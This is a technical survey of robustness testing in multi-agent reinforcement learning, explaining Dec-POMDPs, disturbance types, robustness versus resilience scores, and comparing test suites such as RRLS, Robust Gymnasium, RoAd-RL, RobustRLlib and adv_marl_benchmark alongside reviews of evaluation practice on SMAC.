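# Robustness testing in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why it lags behind single-agent testing, and what a shared platform would need

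## Learning with one agent and with many, and what a robustness test measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment as teammates, opponents, or something in between. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), covers uses such as traffic lights, warehouse order picking, factory scheduling and stock trading.

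Agents often learn in simulation, which rarely matches the environment where they are deployed. A robustness test measures how well trained agents perform when conditions differ from those in training, such as when a sensor becomes noisy, a motor sticks, a message is lost, or a teammate breaks down.

### One agent

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which Zhou and colleagues write as $\langle S, A, R, p, \gamma \rangle$. For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, $S$ is the set of states, meaning every possible arrangement of robot, shelves and parcels. $A$ is the set of actions, such as driving forward or picking something up. The function $p$ gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. $R$ gives the reward, say one point per parcel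 delivered. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, and nowadays it is usually a neural network. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

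With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged in this way because the environment and the policy may both be random.

### A team

With three robots in the warehouse, each can see only the aisle it is in, and what happens next depends on what all three do. Zhou and colleagues point out that the Markov property fails for any one robot, because its own action no longer determines the probabilities of the next state. While the other two are still learning, the same move at the same junction may work in the morning and cause a collision in the afternoon. An agent's effective environment changes as other agents change their behaviour, which is called non-stationarity.

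The usual model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from nine parts:

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, $n$ of them.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states of the whole environment, together with a distribution $b_0$ from which the first state comes.
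- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
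- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor as before. Most work needs only one of the two.

Each agent has a local policy $\pi_i$, which maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action, and the local policies together form the joint policy $\pi$. The history matters because a single observation may give little information about the state. In a classic test problem, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and an agent can open a door or listen for an unreliable hint. Hearing the tiger on the left ten times in a row is much stronger evidence than hearing it once, and a policy that used only the latest hint would ignore the earlier ones.

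The function $O$ already contains noise that the agents have learned to handle, so a test of noisy sensors has to add noise beyond what $O$ supplied in training. Because a policy bases its actions on a history, one false reading can also keep affecting an agent's choices long after the sensor has recovered.

A Dec-POMDP covers only teams with a shared reward. For competitive and mixed settings, Zhou and colleagues use a stochastic game, which has a separate reward function $R^i$ for each agent. Scores are harder to interpret in these settings because a player's return may fall when the player copes badly with a fault or when the opponent plays well.

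### How teams learn

According to Amato, the most common way to train a team is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use anything a simulator can supply, including the true state and every agent's observations and policy. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. One alternative is a central controller that picks every agent's actions. This requires fast and perfect communication, and the space of joint actions to search grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other alternative is fully separate learning, in which each agent trains by itself.

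Five algorithms appear often in work on robustness. Several use a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return and is needed only during training.

- QMIX gives each agent its own estimate of how good each action is and feeds the estimates into a mixing network, whose output never falls when one of them rises. An action that is best for one agent's estimate is then also best for the team's. The team needs the mixing network only in training, as Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*.
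- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and trains each policy with a critic that takes in the information and actions of all agents. With one critic per agent it also works for opponents.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) uses a central critic and limits how far a single update can move a policy.
- IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) applies the same limit, but its critic works from one agent's history at a time.
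- HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) updates the agents one after another, each update allowing for those before it, and gives every agent its own network. That suits agents that differ from one another.

Once deployed, the team runs without the critic or mixing network. If one robot's sensor fails, no component with a view of the whole warehouse can detect that the faulty readings conflict with those of the other robots, unless the designers have built in communication.

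### Where a disturbance can enter

A disturbance is any departure from the training conditions that a test introduces, whether random noise, a fault or a deliberate attack. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks, describes where disturbances can enter one step of a single agent's interaction with its environment. The environment produces a state $s_t$ and a reward $r_t$. A first module may alter both, so that the agent receives $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$ and $\tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t)$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on $\tilde{s}_t$, and a second module may change that action to $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$ before it takes effect. The environment's transition probabilities and rewards may also differ from the nominal ones.

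In a team, all of this can happen to each agent separately, and other things can go wrong too. Zhou and colleagues sort research on robust training by observations, actions, rewards and models, communication, and adversarial policies, which are trained to take legal actions that make other agents fail. With timing as a separate entry, the combined list has seven entries.

| Where it enters | What changes | In the warehouse |
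|---|---|---|
| Observation | Agent $i$ receives $\tilde{o}_i$ in place of $o_i$ | A distance sensor reads too short |
| Action | The environment executes $\tilde{a}_i$ in place of $a_i$ | A robot turns less far than its policy commanded |
| Reward | The learning algorithm receives $\tilde{r}$ in place of $r$ | A scanner counts one parcel twice |
| Transition dynamics | Other probabilities replace $T$ | The floor is wet or the parcels are heavier |
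| Timing | An observation or action arrives some steps late | Camera images lag behind the robot |
| Messages | A message arrives altered, late or not at all | The radio link drops out |
| Identity of another agent | Another policy takes the place of $\pi_j$ | A robot with different software joins the team |

The categories overlap. Gu and colleagues count time delays among the causes of inaccurate observation. In a team, delays deserve their own row because a late reading is correct but old, and robots with different delays act on readings from different moments. Messages can also be classed as actions or observations, since Amato notes that a message is formally an action of the sender and an observation of the receiver. But a broken link is a different fault from a broken sensor, because both robots may be working properly.

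Action disturbances shade into changes of identity. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a large experimental comparison of disturbances, model a disturbed action as a draw from the mixture

$$\epsilon \hat{\pi} + (1 - \epsilon)\pi$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a disturbing policy. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the agent strays on about one step in ten. At $\epsilon = 1$ nothing of the original policy is left, and the teammates are in effect working with a stranger.

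Here $\epsilon$ is the budget, the limit on how large or how frequent a disturbance may be. For a sensor, the budget would instead limit how far the false reading can be from the true one. A team test also needs a victim set, the agents the disturbance acts on directly. "Sensor noise of 0.1" describes a test for one robot almost completely, but for three robots it leaves open whether one or all of them have bad readings.

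A policy does not take the reward as an input, as Amato stresses; only the learning algorithm uses it. Corrupting the reward therefore does not affect the behaviour of a frozen policy, one whose network no longer changes, but it can do a lot of damage while agents are learning.

The same distinction applies to attacks in general. Zhou and colleagues separate adversarial attacks on trained agents from data poisoning and backdoors, which happen during training. In data poisoning, an attacker might alter the rewards in a stored dataset so that each agent learns a harmful policy. With a backdoor, the attacker trains the agents to react to a trigger, and the team behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers also deliberately disturb training to make agents more robust. A score from a disturbed training run is evidence about the learning algorithm, while a score from a frozen policy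 is evidence about one trained team. The two are easy to confuse, which makes results hard to compare.

### Robustness and resilience

A test of a frozen team can ask how it performs while the disturbance lasts, or how it performs once the disturbance is over. Li and colleagues reserve a word for each. In slightly shortened notation, their robustness score for a fixed joint policy $\pi$ is

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\big|\, \pi, u \,\big] \Big]$$

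The formula adds up the discounted rewards the team earns when it starts from a state $s_0$, drawn from the usual distribution $\rho_0$ (Amato's $b_0$), and runs with disturbance $u$ switched on. It averages this sum over the chance events in those runs, then over the disturbances in the set $\mathcal{U}$. In practice, a tester estimates these averages from a finite number of episodes and repeats the work with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) to see how much the result varies by chance.

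Zhou and colleagues define robustness by the worst case, using a minimum over the permitted disturbances instead of the outer average. A hypothetical team that scores 20 under each of nine disturbances and 0 under a tenth has an average of 18 and a worst case of 0. The average may be enough for someone planning for random sensor noise, but someone expecting an attacker should look at the worst case.

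Resilience is performance after the disturbance has ended, starting from the state it left behind:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, \gamma^{t_u} r_{t_u} + \gamma^{t_u+1} r_{t_u+1} + \dots \,\big|\, \pi,\; s_0 = s_u \,\big] \Big]$$

Here $s_u$ is the team's state at time $t_u$, after the disturbance has acted, and $\rho_u$ is the distribution of such states. The inner expectation is taken under $\pi$ alone because the disturbance $u$ is off by then.

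The notation is inconsistent because the sum starts at $t_u$, while the condition $s_0 = s_u$ puts the same moment at time zero. Read literally, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a disturbance that ends at step 100, the formula would shrink every later reward to 37% or less of its value, and a team would seem to recover badly merely because the disturbance came late. The experimental procedure of Li and colleagues starts a new episode from the disturbed state, so the sensible reading restarts the clock at zero. Their software also clears the memory of recurrent networks (networks that carry information from step to step) before a run, which erases any false readings an agent has stored. The test therefore measures only recovery from a bad situation, and an agent that those readings would have continued to mislead in real use may pass it.

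Li and colleagues illustrate robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. The grid's robustness is how much of its performance it keeps during sensor noise, voltage swings or an earthquake, and its resilience is how well it stabilises and returns to normal operation afterwards.

In an invented example, three warehouse robots deliver 20 parcels per episode when undisturbed and 12 with noise on their sensors. The tester then switches the noise off and restarts the robots from the positions they ended up in, and they deliver 17. Without discounting, the formulas give a robustness score of 12 and a resilience score of 17. Deliveries fall by 8 parcels, or 40%, during the noise, and by 3, or 15%, when the robots start from the positions it left them in. A second team that delivers 20 parcels undisturbed, 17 during the noise and 12 afterwards works better through the noise but recovers less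 well from it. The average of the two disturbed scores is 14.5 for both teams, so it doesn't show this difference.

The robots may have delivered only 17 parcels because they recover poorly, or because the noise left them in the far corner of the building, from where no policy could have delivered more in the time. The tester cannot tell which from the resilience score without also knowing what a good policy could achieve from the same state.

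Many papers use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. Li and colleagues name several, including one from their own group. Gu and colleagues describe robust reinforcement learning as an effort to improve "resilience". *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) defines resilience as the ability to maintain desirable behaviour despite disturbances, which Li and colleagues would call robustness, and measures it by the number or frequency of disturbances needed to make a strategy fail. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how long agents take to return to optimal actions after a change and how long they then keep taking them. A resilience score may therefore be a return, a count of disturbances or a number of time steps, and these cannot be converted into one another without more information about the task.

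Robustness tests for single agents are closer to having common software and measures than tests for teams of agents are. Why are the tests for teams less developed? And which algorithms, environments, disturbances and scores would a shared platform need so that two laboratories could test different teams and compare the results?

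## What existing test software covers for one agent and for many

Most single-agent environments share two functions, `reset`, which starts an episode, and `step`, which takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward. Gymnasium, the successor to a library that OpenAI published in 2016, made this pair the usual interface. Everything an agent observes or does passes through these calls, so a programmer can wrap the environment in code that falsifies observations or actions without changing the agent's code or the environment's. Four suites that test the robustness of single agents came out between June 2024 and October 2026, and all four work with Gymnasium environments.

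### Suites for one agent

For the earliest suite, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, took six simulated machines from the physics simulator MuJoCo, among them a four-legged ant, a one-legged hopper and a pole balanced on a cart. They added two functions to the Gymnasium interface, one that reads the machine's physical parameters and one that sets them. A tester can vary one, two or three parameters at once within a stated range, and the ranges are wide: the torso mass of a humanoid that has to stand up runs from 0.1 to 16. A second group of disturbances pushes on points of the body. The goal is the best worst case,

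$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, p)$$

where $J(\pi, p)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under physics $p$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of permitted physics. The worst case has two versions. In the static one, a single $p$ applies for the whole run. In the dynamic one, an adversary chooses again at every step, after seeing the state and the agent's action. Zouitine and colleagues tested their four baseline algorithms in static environments.

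In 2025 Gu and colleagues expanded the range of tasks to over sixty, from eleven families. The tester picks a task, then one or more of the disturbance modules described earlier, and then whether they act at every step, once an episode, or at intervals. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and any algorithm can serve as the adversary. In one experiment the adversary was a large language model, which received the robot's state and reward and returned a falsified state. This reduced a simulated ant's performance more than uniform random noise did.

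RoAd-RL handles only one kind of disturbance, attacks on observations, but divides the test into four interchangeable parts. A Policy turns an observation into an action. An Attack alters the observation within a budget, a Defense tries to clean it before the policy receives it, and a Metric turns the finished episodes into a score. To try it out, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, trained three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on a moon-landing task and a highway-driving task, which gave six agents. The simplest of their three attacks computes

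$$\tilde{o} = o + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}(\pi, o)\big)$$

One attack shifts every number in the observation $o$ by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the policy's loss $\mathcal{L}$. Another takes ten smaller steps of this kind, and a third changes only the two most influential numbers at a time. Including a no-attack condition made four attack conditions, and seven defences plus a no-defence condition made eight, so there were $6 \times 4 \times 8 = 192$ configurations. Each ran at five budgets with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for 115,200 episodes in all.

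The main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the unattacked agent. A score of 1.0 means no loss. Two results show that a tester could easily misread the score.

Some defences did more harm than the attacks. On the moon-landing task, the one-step attack reduced the DQN agent's score to 0.793. The agent scored −0.453 with a defence that clips unusual readings, and −2.018 with one that detects suspicious readings and replaces them with the last clean one. On the highway task, the attack barely affected SAC, which scored 1.002, but its score fell to 0.153 when the same detector was switched on. Mohan and colleagues recommend averaging the last three observations, which raised SAC's score from 0.590 to 0.752 in its worst moon-landing case. But on the highway, averaging cut SAC's score to about 0.54, which fits poorly with their summary that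 smoothing performs consistently well.

Another misleading result came from a PPO agent that scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack on the moon-landing task. The agent had learned the task poorly. Its best average reward in training was 122.5, against 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and Mohan and colleagues think that small disturbances sometimes improved its performance. Dividing by a poor clean result also inflates every change, which probably explains why the same agent scored below −16 with outlier clipping. The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 reported combinations of attack and defence, including defences that severely reduced SAC's performance on the same task. A policy that hardly uses its observations would produce this pattern without being robust.

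RobustRLlib, the newest of the four, is mainly a library of algorithms. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, put 17 robust training methods and six standard ones behind one interface, because the existing code was scattered over separate projects with separate training procedures. They describe every disturbance by seven fields. Take a push on the torso of the one-legged hopper:

- **Source**, where the disturbance enters: the transition dynamics.
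- **Factor**, the quantity it changes: the force on the torso.
- **Mode**, how the software constructs it: non-stationary, meaning that it varies over time or comes and goes.
- **Magnitude**: 60 newtons.
- **Resampling rule**, when the software draws new random values: a random direction for each push.
- **Schedule**, when it acts: 12 steps in every 250.
- **Seed**, which makes the random draws repeatable.

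Two tests described as "sensor noise of 0.1" have the same source and magnitude but can still differ a lot in the resampling rule. If the software draws a new sensor error at every step, the errors largely average out over several readings, but an error it draws once and holds for the episode is a bias that averaging cannot remove.

Chen and colleagues score a return $\bar{R}$ as

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

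with both reference returns fixed for each task. For the hopper they are −20.27, from a random policy, and 3,234.3, from an expert, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Because the references do not depend on the agent under test, a bad policy gets a low score here and cannot reach 1.4 times its own mediocre baseline.

Of the 273 disturbance configurations, 220 form a grid, 44 isolate individual sources of disturbance, and nine belong to the experiments with combined disturbances and their parts. In the grid, robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the harshest, and both kinds of method did worse as the disturbances got harsher. When several disturbances acted together, the two robust methods tested scored less than half of what they did without disturbances.

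Chen and colleagues conclude from the isolated tests that the disturbance a method claims to target does not reliably predict where it is strong. Among methods that learn by interacting with an environment, one that trains with randomised physics (DR-SAC) did best under changed physics and also under delayed execution. One that trains against falsified observations (ATLA-SA-PPO) did best when observations were disturbed and also when actions were. The claimed target therefore predicted one strength of each method but missed another. For methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the leader changed with the source of disturbance. Nearly all of these results come from one simulated hopper, and the 44 configurations are 22 settings, each used once for interactive and once for fixed-dataset learning. The results are weak evidence for a general rule about methods, but they are a good reason to test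 a method outside its declared speciality.

Return can also hide a fault. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods reached the same 99.6% success rate, but one stayed within the limit on joint-related cost in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

### What these suites offer for teams

RRLS has no team tasks, and its Policy interface takes one observation and returns one action. Mohan and colleagues list multi-agent environments as future work. In each of RobustRLlib's 14 tasks, a single policy controls the whole machine. In the task with two robot arms, for example, one network commands all 14 action dimensions. None of RobustRLlib's algorithms trains a team. None of its seven fields specifies a victim set either, so in a task with three hoppers, "60 newtons on the torso" would not identify which hopper to push.

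Robust Gymnasium includes twelve multi-agent tasks from MAMuJoCo, which divides the joints of simulated robots among several agents. Gu and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO on a running cheetah in which two agents control three joints each. Both algorithms performed worse when they added random noise to both agents' observations, actions or rewards during training. In a further experiment with MAPPO, they disturbed only some of the agents, and performance fell less. They used five seeds for these runs and three for single-agent runs, because results for teams tend to vary more.

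This evidence is useful but narrow. The reported experiments cover only one of the twelve tasks, and all of them included the disturbance during training, so they do not show how a team would cope if its policies were fixed before the disturbance appeared. Team tasks support disturbances to observations, actions and rewards, while tasks for single MuJoCo robots also support changes to the dynamics. And because the agents in MAMuJoCo share a body, a failed agent is more like a lame leg than a warehouse robot that has stopped communicating.

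### Software written for teams

Test software for teams goes back to 2022, when Guo, Chen and colleagues presented MARLSafe as the first robustness testing framework for cooperative teams in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. MARLSafe attacks states, actions and rewards in SMAC, the set of small StarCraft battles long used to test cooperation. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added a search for the agents whose failure would hurt the team most. The earlier tests it reviews fixed the victim agents in advance.

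The broadest software for teams described here is the code that Li and colleagues released with their study in October 2025, under the name `adv_marl_benchmark`. Its central idea is to hide a whole team behind one piece of code, the Agent class. To test a team that somebody has already trained, the user supplies the network weights and writes three functions:

- `restore()` loads the weights.
- `prep_rollout()` prepares the team for an episode.
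- `perform()` returns the agents' probabilities for their next actions.

Six more functions are necessary only if the software will also train the team. They collect experience, prepare for training, sample actions, update the networks, save them, and process observations. Earlier libraries, including EPyMARL and the original MAPPO code, split an agent into an actor, a critic and a mixer. Li and colleagues argue that this split makes it hard for outsiders to bring in their own code. Their version requires less knowledge of how a team learned, which suits tests that need only the team's behaviour. But white-box attacks also need gradients, so only some of the tests could be run on a team delivered as a closed program.

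Environments must implement `reset()` and `step()`, as in Gymnasium, and must accept new parameter values if the tester wants to change the physics. The software comes with the four families of environments used in the study: robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. It also includes five familiar research benchmarks, among them SMAC, multi-agent MuJoCo and a football game.

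Disturbances act between the two sides. The software alters observations after collecting them from the environment, and alters actions after the victim has produced its probabilities. For environmental disturbances it draws new parameters from preset ranges. The study used 13 disturbances:

- Six act on observations: random noise, a gradient attack that looks one step ahead, and a learned attack, each against all agents or against one.
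- Six act on actions: random actions, greedy bad actions and a learned harmful policy, again against all or one.
- One changes the environment for everybody.

A script then generates the commands for a batch of tests. In Li and colleagues' example, one line for one task and one algorithm generates 256 commands.

For someone testing a team of agents, this comes much closer to what the single-agent suites provide, but it still has gaps. It can disturb either one agent or all of them, although the largest voltage task has 38 agents and a fault might well affect five. No disturbance acts directly on messages, although the traffic agents receive messages from their neighbours. It also doesn't include delays.

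Some of the definitions would also make a test harder for another laboratory to repeat. The greedy action disturbance picks the action with the lowest estimated value if the algorithm estimates action values, and otherwise the action to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. MADDPG's critic supplies these estimates and MAPPO's usually does not, so the same name may refer to two different tests. The environmental ranges also include some reward settings, such as the reward for drone collisions. Changing that reward for a frozen team can change the score without changing how any drone flies.

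The budget for a single victim is unclear too. The main text of the study gives 0.2 for both observations and actions. In the appendix, the learned harmful policy controls its single victim with probability 1, which amounts to replacing a teammate. A printed command for an observation attack, with the all-agents option off, uses 0.1. Any of these settings might be reasonable, but they are different tests, and a complete record in the style of RobustRLlib's seven fields would show which one produced each result.

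Other recent work on teams comes with experiments or code but has a different purpose. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) ran attacks in 22 environments, a wide range for a study of attacks, in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In May 2026, Lee, Kang and colleagues released code for *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which trains teams to withstand broken coordination, and they also tested the teams with agents missing. A test suite could use material from both papers, but a laboratory that wanted to compare its own team with theirs would still have to rebuild the tests around its own team.

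### General multi-agent libraries

A robustness platform could build on general libraries that already handle much of the basic work of training teams. PettingZoo provides a standard interface for multi-agent environments, roughly as Gymnasium does for single-agent ones, and lets agents act simultaneously or in turn. EPyMARL collects common cooperative algorithms and settings for comparing them. MARLlib connects a larger set of algorithms to many environments through one interface. BenchMARL focuses on making training runs comparable through shared configurations and reporting. JaxMARL rewrites environments and algorithms to run on graphics processors, which makes it practical to simulate large numbers of episodes in parallel.

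These libraries are for training teams and comparing their performance, usually under their training conditions. A user can add noise with a wrapper, as in the single-agent case, but has to decide which agents get the noise, whether they all get the same noise, how strong it is and what to measure. The next user will decide differently. A robustness suite has to make those decisions and include the code to carry them out.

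### The tools side by side

The table compares the four general robustness suites with Li and colleagues' code. Its last three rows list what the developers documented or tested. Most of the tools can be extended.

| | RRLS | Robust Gymnasium | RoAd-RL | RobustRLlib | `adv_marl_benchmark` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 | October 2025 |
| Number of agents | One | One; several in 12 tasks | One | One | Several, up to 38 in the study |
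| Disturbances | Physical parameters, outside forces | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | Observations | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards and costs, delays, appearance and goals | Observations, actions, environment parameters |
| Choice of victims | Not applicable | All agents or some | Not applicable | Not applicable | All agents or one |
| Algorithms | 4 baselines | 10 tested, 2 of them for teams | 3 | 17 robust, 6 standard | 3 in the study |
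| Environments | 6 tasks | Over 60 tasks | Moon landing, highway driving | 14 tasks | 18 tasks in the study, plus 5 research benchmarks |
| Metrics | Worst-case and average return | Mainly return | Area under the return–budget curve, tail risk, safety violations | Return on a fixed scale, survival, cost limits | Return during a disturbance and after it |

Going by these entries, existing software already covers some multi-agent testing. Li and colleagues cover more kinds of disturbance than RRLS or RoAd-RL, and they measure recovery, which none of the single-agent suites reports as a separate score. Single-agent software has a larger number of robust training methods ready for comparison, covers delays and combined disturbances better, and lets testers specify a disturbance more exactly.

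Tables like this one tend to favor the work of whoever makes them. Chen and colleagues compare RobustRLlib with six other systems, and only RobustRLlib has the top entry in every column. Their table has no column for the number of agents, where RobustRLlib would have ranked below Robust Gymnasium. Mohan and colleagues compare RoAd-RL with five other projects but leave out RRLS and Robust Gymnasium.

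Even an accurate entry in a feature table reveals little about a feature's quality or use. Robust Gymnasium has twelve team tasks, but the published team experiments use only one. RoAd-RL's seven defences count as seven features, including the ones that did more damage than the attacks. A table also doesn't show whether the code still installs, whether the default budgets are sensible, or whether anyone other than the developers has run it. It also omits how widely the software has been adopted, which matters a great deal for a standard.

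The single-agent suites also lack a common standard. RoAd-RL divides each result by the agent's own clean performance, while RobustRLlib uses fixed references, so a score of 0.8 in RoAd-RL is not equivalent to a score of 80 in RobustRLlib. Zouitine, Gu, Mohan and Chen, each with colleagues, introduce their software by complaining that existing tests are fragmented or not comparable, and that complaint still applied in October 2026.

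### Which came first

Research on attacks started earlier for single agents than for cooperative teams. Mohan and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues (2017) with first showing systematically that small, calculated changes to observations can badly degrade a trained policy. An early counterpart for cooperative teams came about three years later, when Lin and colleagues (2020) lowered a team's reward by altering what one fixed agent observed.

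Whether single agents or teams got test software first depends on which software counts. The Real-World RL suite (Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2020) let testers disturb single agents in several ways, including delays, two years before MARLSafe appeared for teams, but it covers practical difficulties in general. Among software made specifically for robustness, MARLSafe (April 2022) is two years older than the single-agent benchmark RRLS, which Gu and colleagues still described in 2025 as the only existing benchmark designed for that purpose. Teams were therefore not clearly late in getting a first framework, but in 2023 Zhou and colleagues described robustness testing and training for teams as being at an early stage.

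Single-agent and multi-agent testing have since differed partly in how much later tools built on earlier ones. On the single-agent side, RRLS took its disturbance ranges from two earlier robust training methods, and RobustRLlib kept Robust Gymnasium's interface for random disturbances and extended it. Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi worked on both Robust Gymnasium and RobustRLlib. On the multi-agent side, Jun Guo and Simin Li of Beihang University in Beijing worked on both MARLSafe and `adv_marl_benchmark`. But those two are three and a half years apart, and the design of the 2025 software comes mainly from general training code such as that of MAPPO and HAPPO.

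## What reviews of published studies say about how teams are tested

Several groups have reviewed large numbers of published papers to find out how researchers test teams of agents. The two main reviews of cooperative teams cover papers from 2016 to 2022, so they describe past practice. Both recorded how papers measured ordinary performance, and neither counted robustness tests. Their findings still matter for robustness, because a robustness test compares a team's performance with and without a disturbance, and an unreliable figure for the undisturbed team makes the comparison unreliable.

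### Two counts of cooperative papers

For *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for terms such as "Multi-agent RL" and "Benchmarking MARL", and added papers from reference lists. They kept peer-reviewed papers in English that dealt only with cooperative teams. This left 75 papers, published between 2016 and April 2022. They recorded by hand each paper's algorithms, environments, number of runs, metrics and measure of spread.

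Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of spread, such as a standard deviation or a confidence interval. Some were based on a single run and others left the figure out, so readers cannot tell whether the difference between two algorithms is larger than chance would produce. Many papers also omitted how often teams were evaluated during training, or over how many episodes. Studies using SMAC usually had around five training runs, half the number Gorsane and colleagues recommend.

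QMIX, the most popular algorithm, appears in 35 of the papers, and its reported win rates on the same SMAC battle can differ widely. Gorsane and colleagues looked more closely at one battle, MMM2. Different environment versions and training lengths explained some of the variation, but win rates still differed between papers that matched on both of these and on every other reported detail. The remaining differences presumably come from details that researchers didn't report.

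Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of battles can change how algorithms compare. They used raw data that SMAC's developers had published, with five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 battles. Across all 14, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' estimates instead of feeding them into a mixing network. When they picked only two easy, two medium and two hard battles, a common mix in published papers, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. A robustness study involves more choices of this kind, since researchers also pick the disturbances, the budgets and the victims.

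The follow-up, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), added 29 papers from April to December 2022, selected by the same standards. Papers still reported conflicting scores for QMIX, except on easy battles that newer algorithms almost always win. The share of papers that stated their number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. A fifth of the new papers did not state how they combined their results into a single number.

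The follow-up reports that the tendency to display a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%, but these percentages almost certainly refer to papers without such a measure. In the earlier count, about a third of papers (26 of 75) did not report spread, which would mean that the practice hardly changed. Small shifts in these figures deserve little weight anyway, because there are few new papers and some of the percentages do not match a total of 29. For example, the 25.8% that used MADDPG would be 7.5 papers. The two counts also share four authors, so the follow-up is not an independent check.

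Unlike the earlier evidence, the more recent evidence consists of expert judgements. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) says the leading cooperative algorithms are still mostly evaluated on SMAC and a football game, and may be overfitted to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from August 2026, calls multi-agent evaluation fragile because a method can look strong thanks to one map, one number of agents, one implementation detail or one seed. These judgements suggest that the old problems persist, but they don't show whether papers now report spread more often than in 2022.

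### What the popular environments can test

SMAC appears in 37 of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed. The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), in which simple agents move in two dimensions and sometimes send messages, appears in 33. Researchers usually tested a team on the same map and under the same conditions as in training. By 2021 the best algorithms won close to 100% of episodes on most of the popular SMAC maps.

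Win rates near 100% make SMAC a poor place to compare undisturbed teams, but it may still be suitable for testing robustness, because two teams that win every battle may cope very differently with a broken sensor. A more serious problem is that some battles require hardly any use of sensors.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022, *SMACv2*) trained SMAC teams whose agents received only the current time step and their own identity number. These agents could not see friends or enemies, so they could only learn a timetable of actions, called an open-loop policy. With MAPPO, open-loop teams did as well as normal ones on four maps (`bane_vs_bane`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `2s3z`). On several others they did worse but still won often. There were only four maps on which neither MAPPO nor QMIX produced a good open-loop team. The timetables work because SMAC starts every episode of a map with the same units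 in the same places, and little happens at random afterwards.

Adding noise to an open-loop team's observations won't change its performance, however large the noise budget. A perfect robustness score would then be meaningless, as it may have been for the PPO agent in RoAd-RL's highway task. The maps concerned are widely used. Gorsane and colleagues counted 18 papers that tested QMIX or its variants on `2s3z`, the most for any map, and 14 on `3s5z`, which tied for second. MARLSafe also ran its attacks in SMAC.

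The open-loop experiment shows that a team can win these maps without using its observations, but it doesn't show that normally trained teams ignore theirs. Ellis and colleagues tried to get closer to normal teams by having a model predict a trained QMIX team's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. For most of an episode, the predictions were off by only 5 to 10% of the average estimate. But the estimates could change with the time step simply because less reward remains as a battle goes on, even if each agent chooses its actions by watching the enemy. Researchers therefore need to test each SMAC team to find out whether it reacts to its observations.

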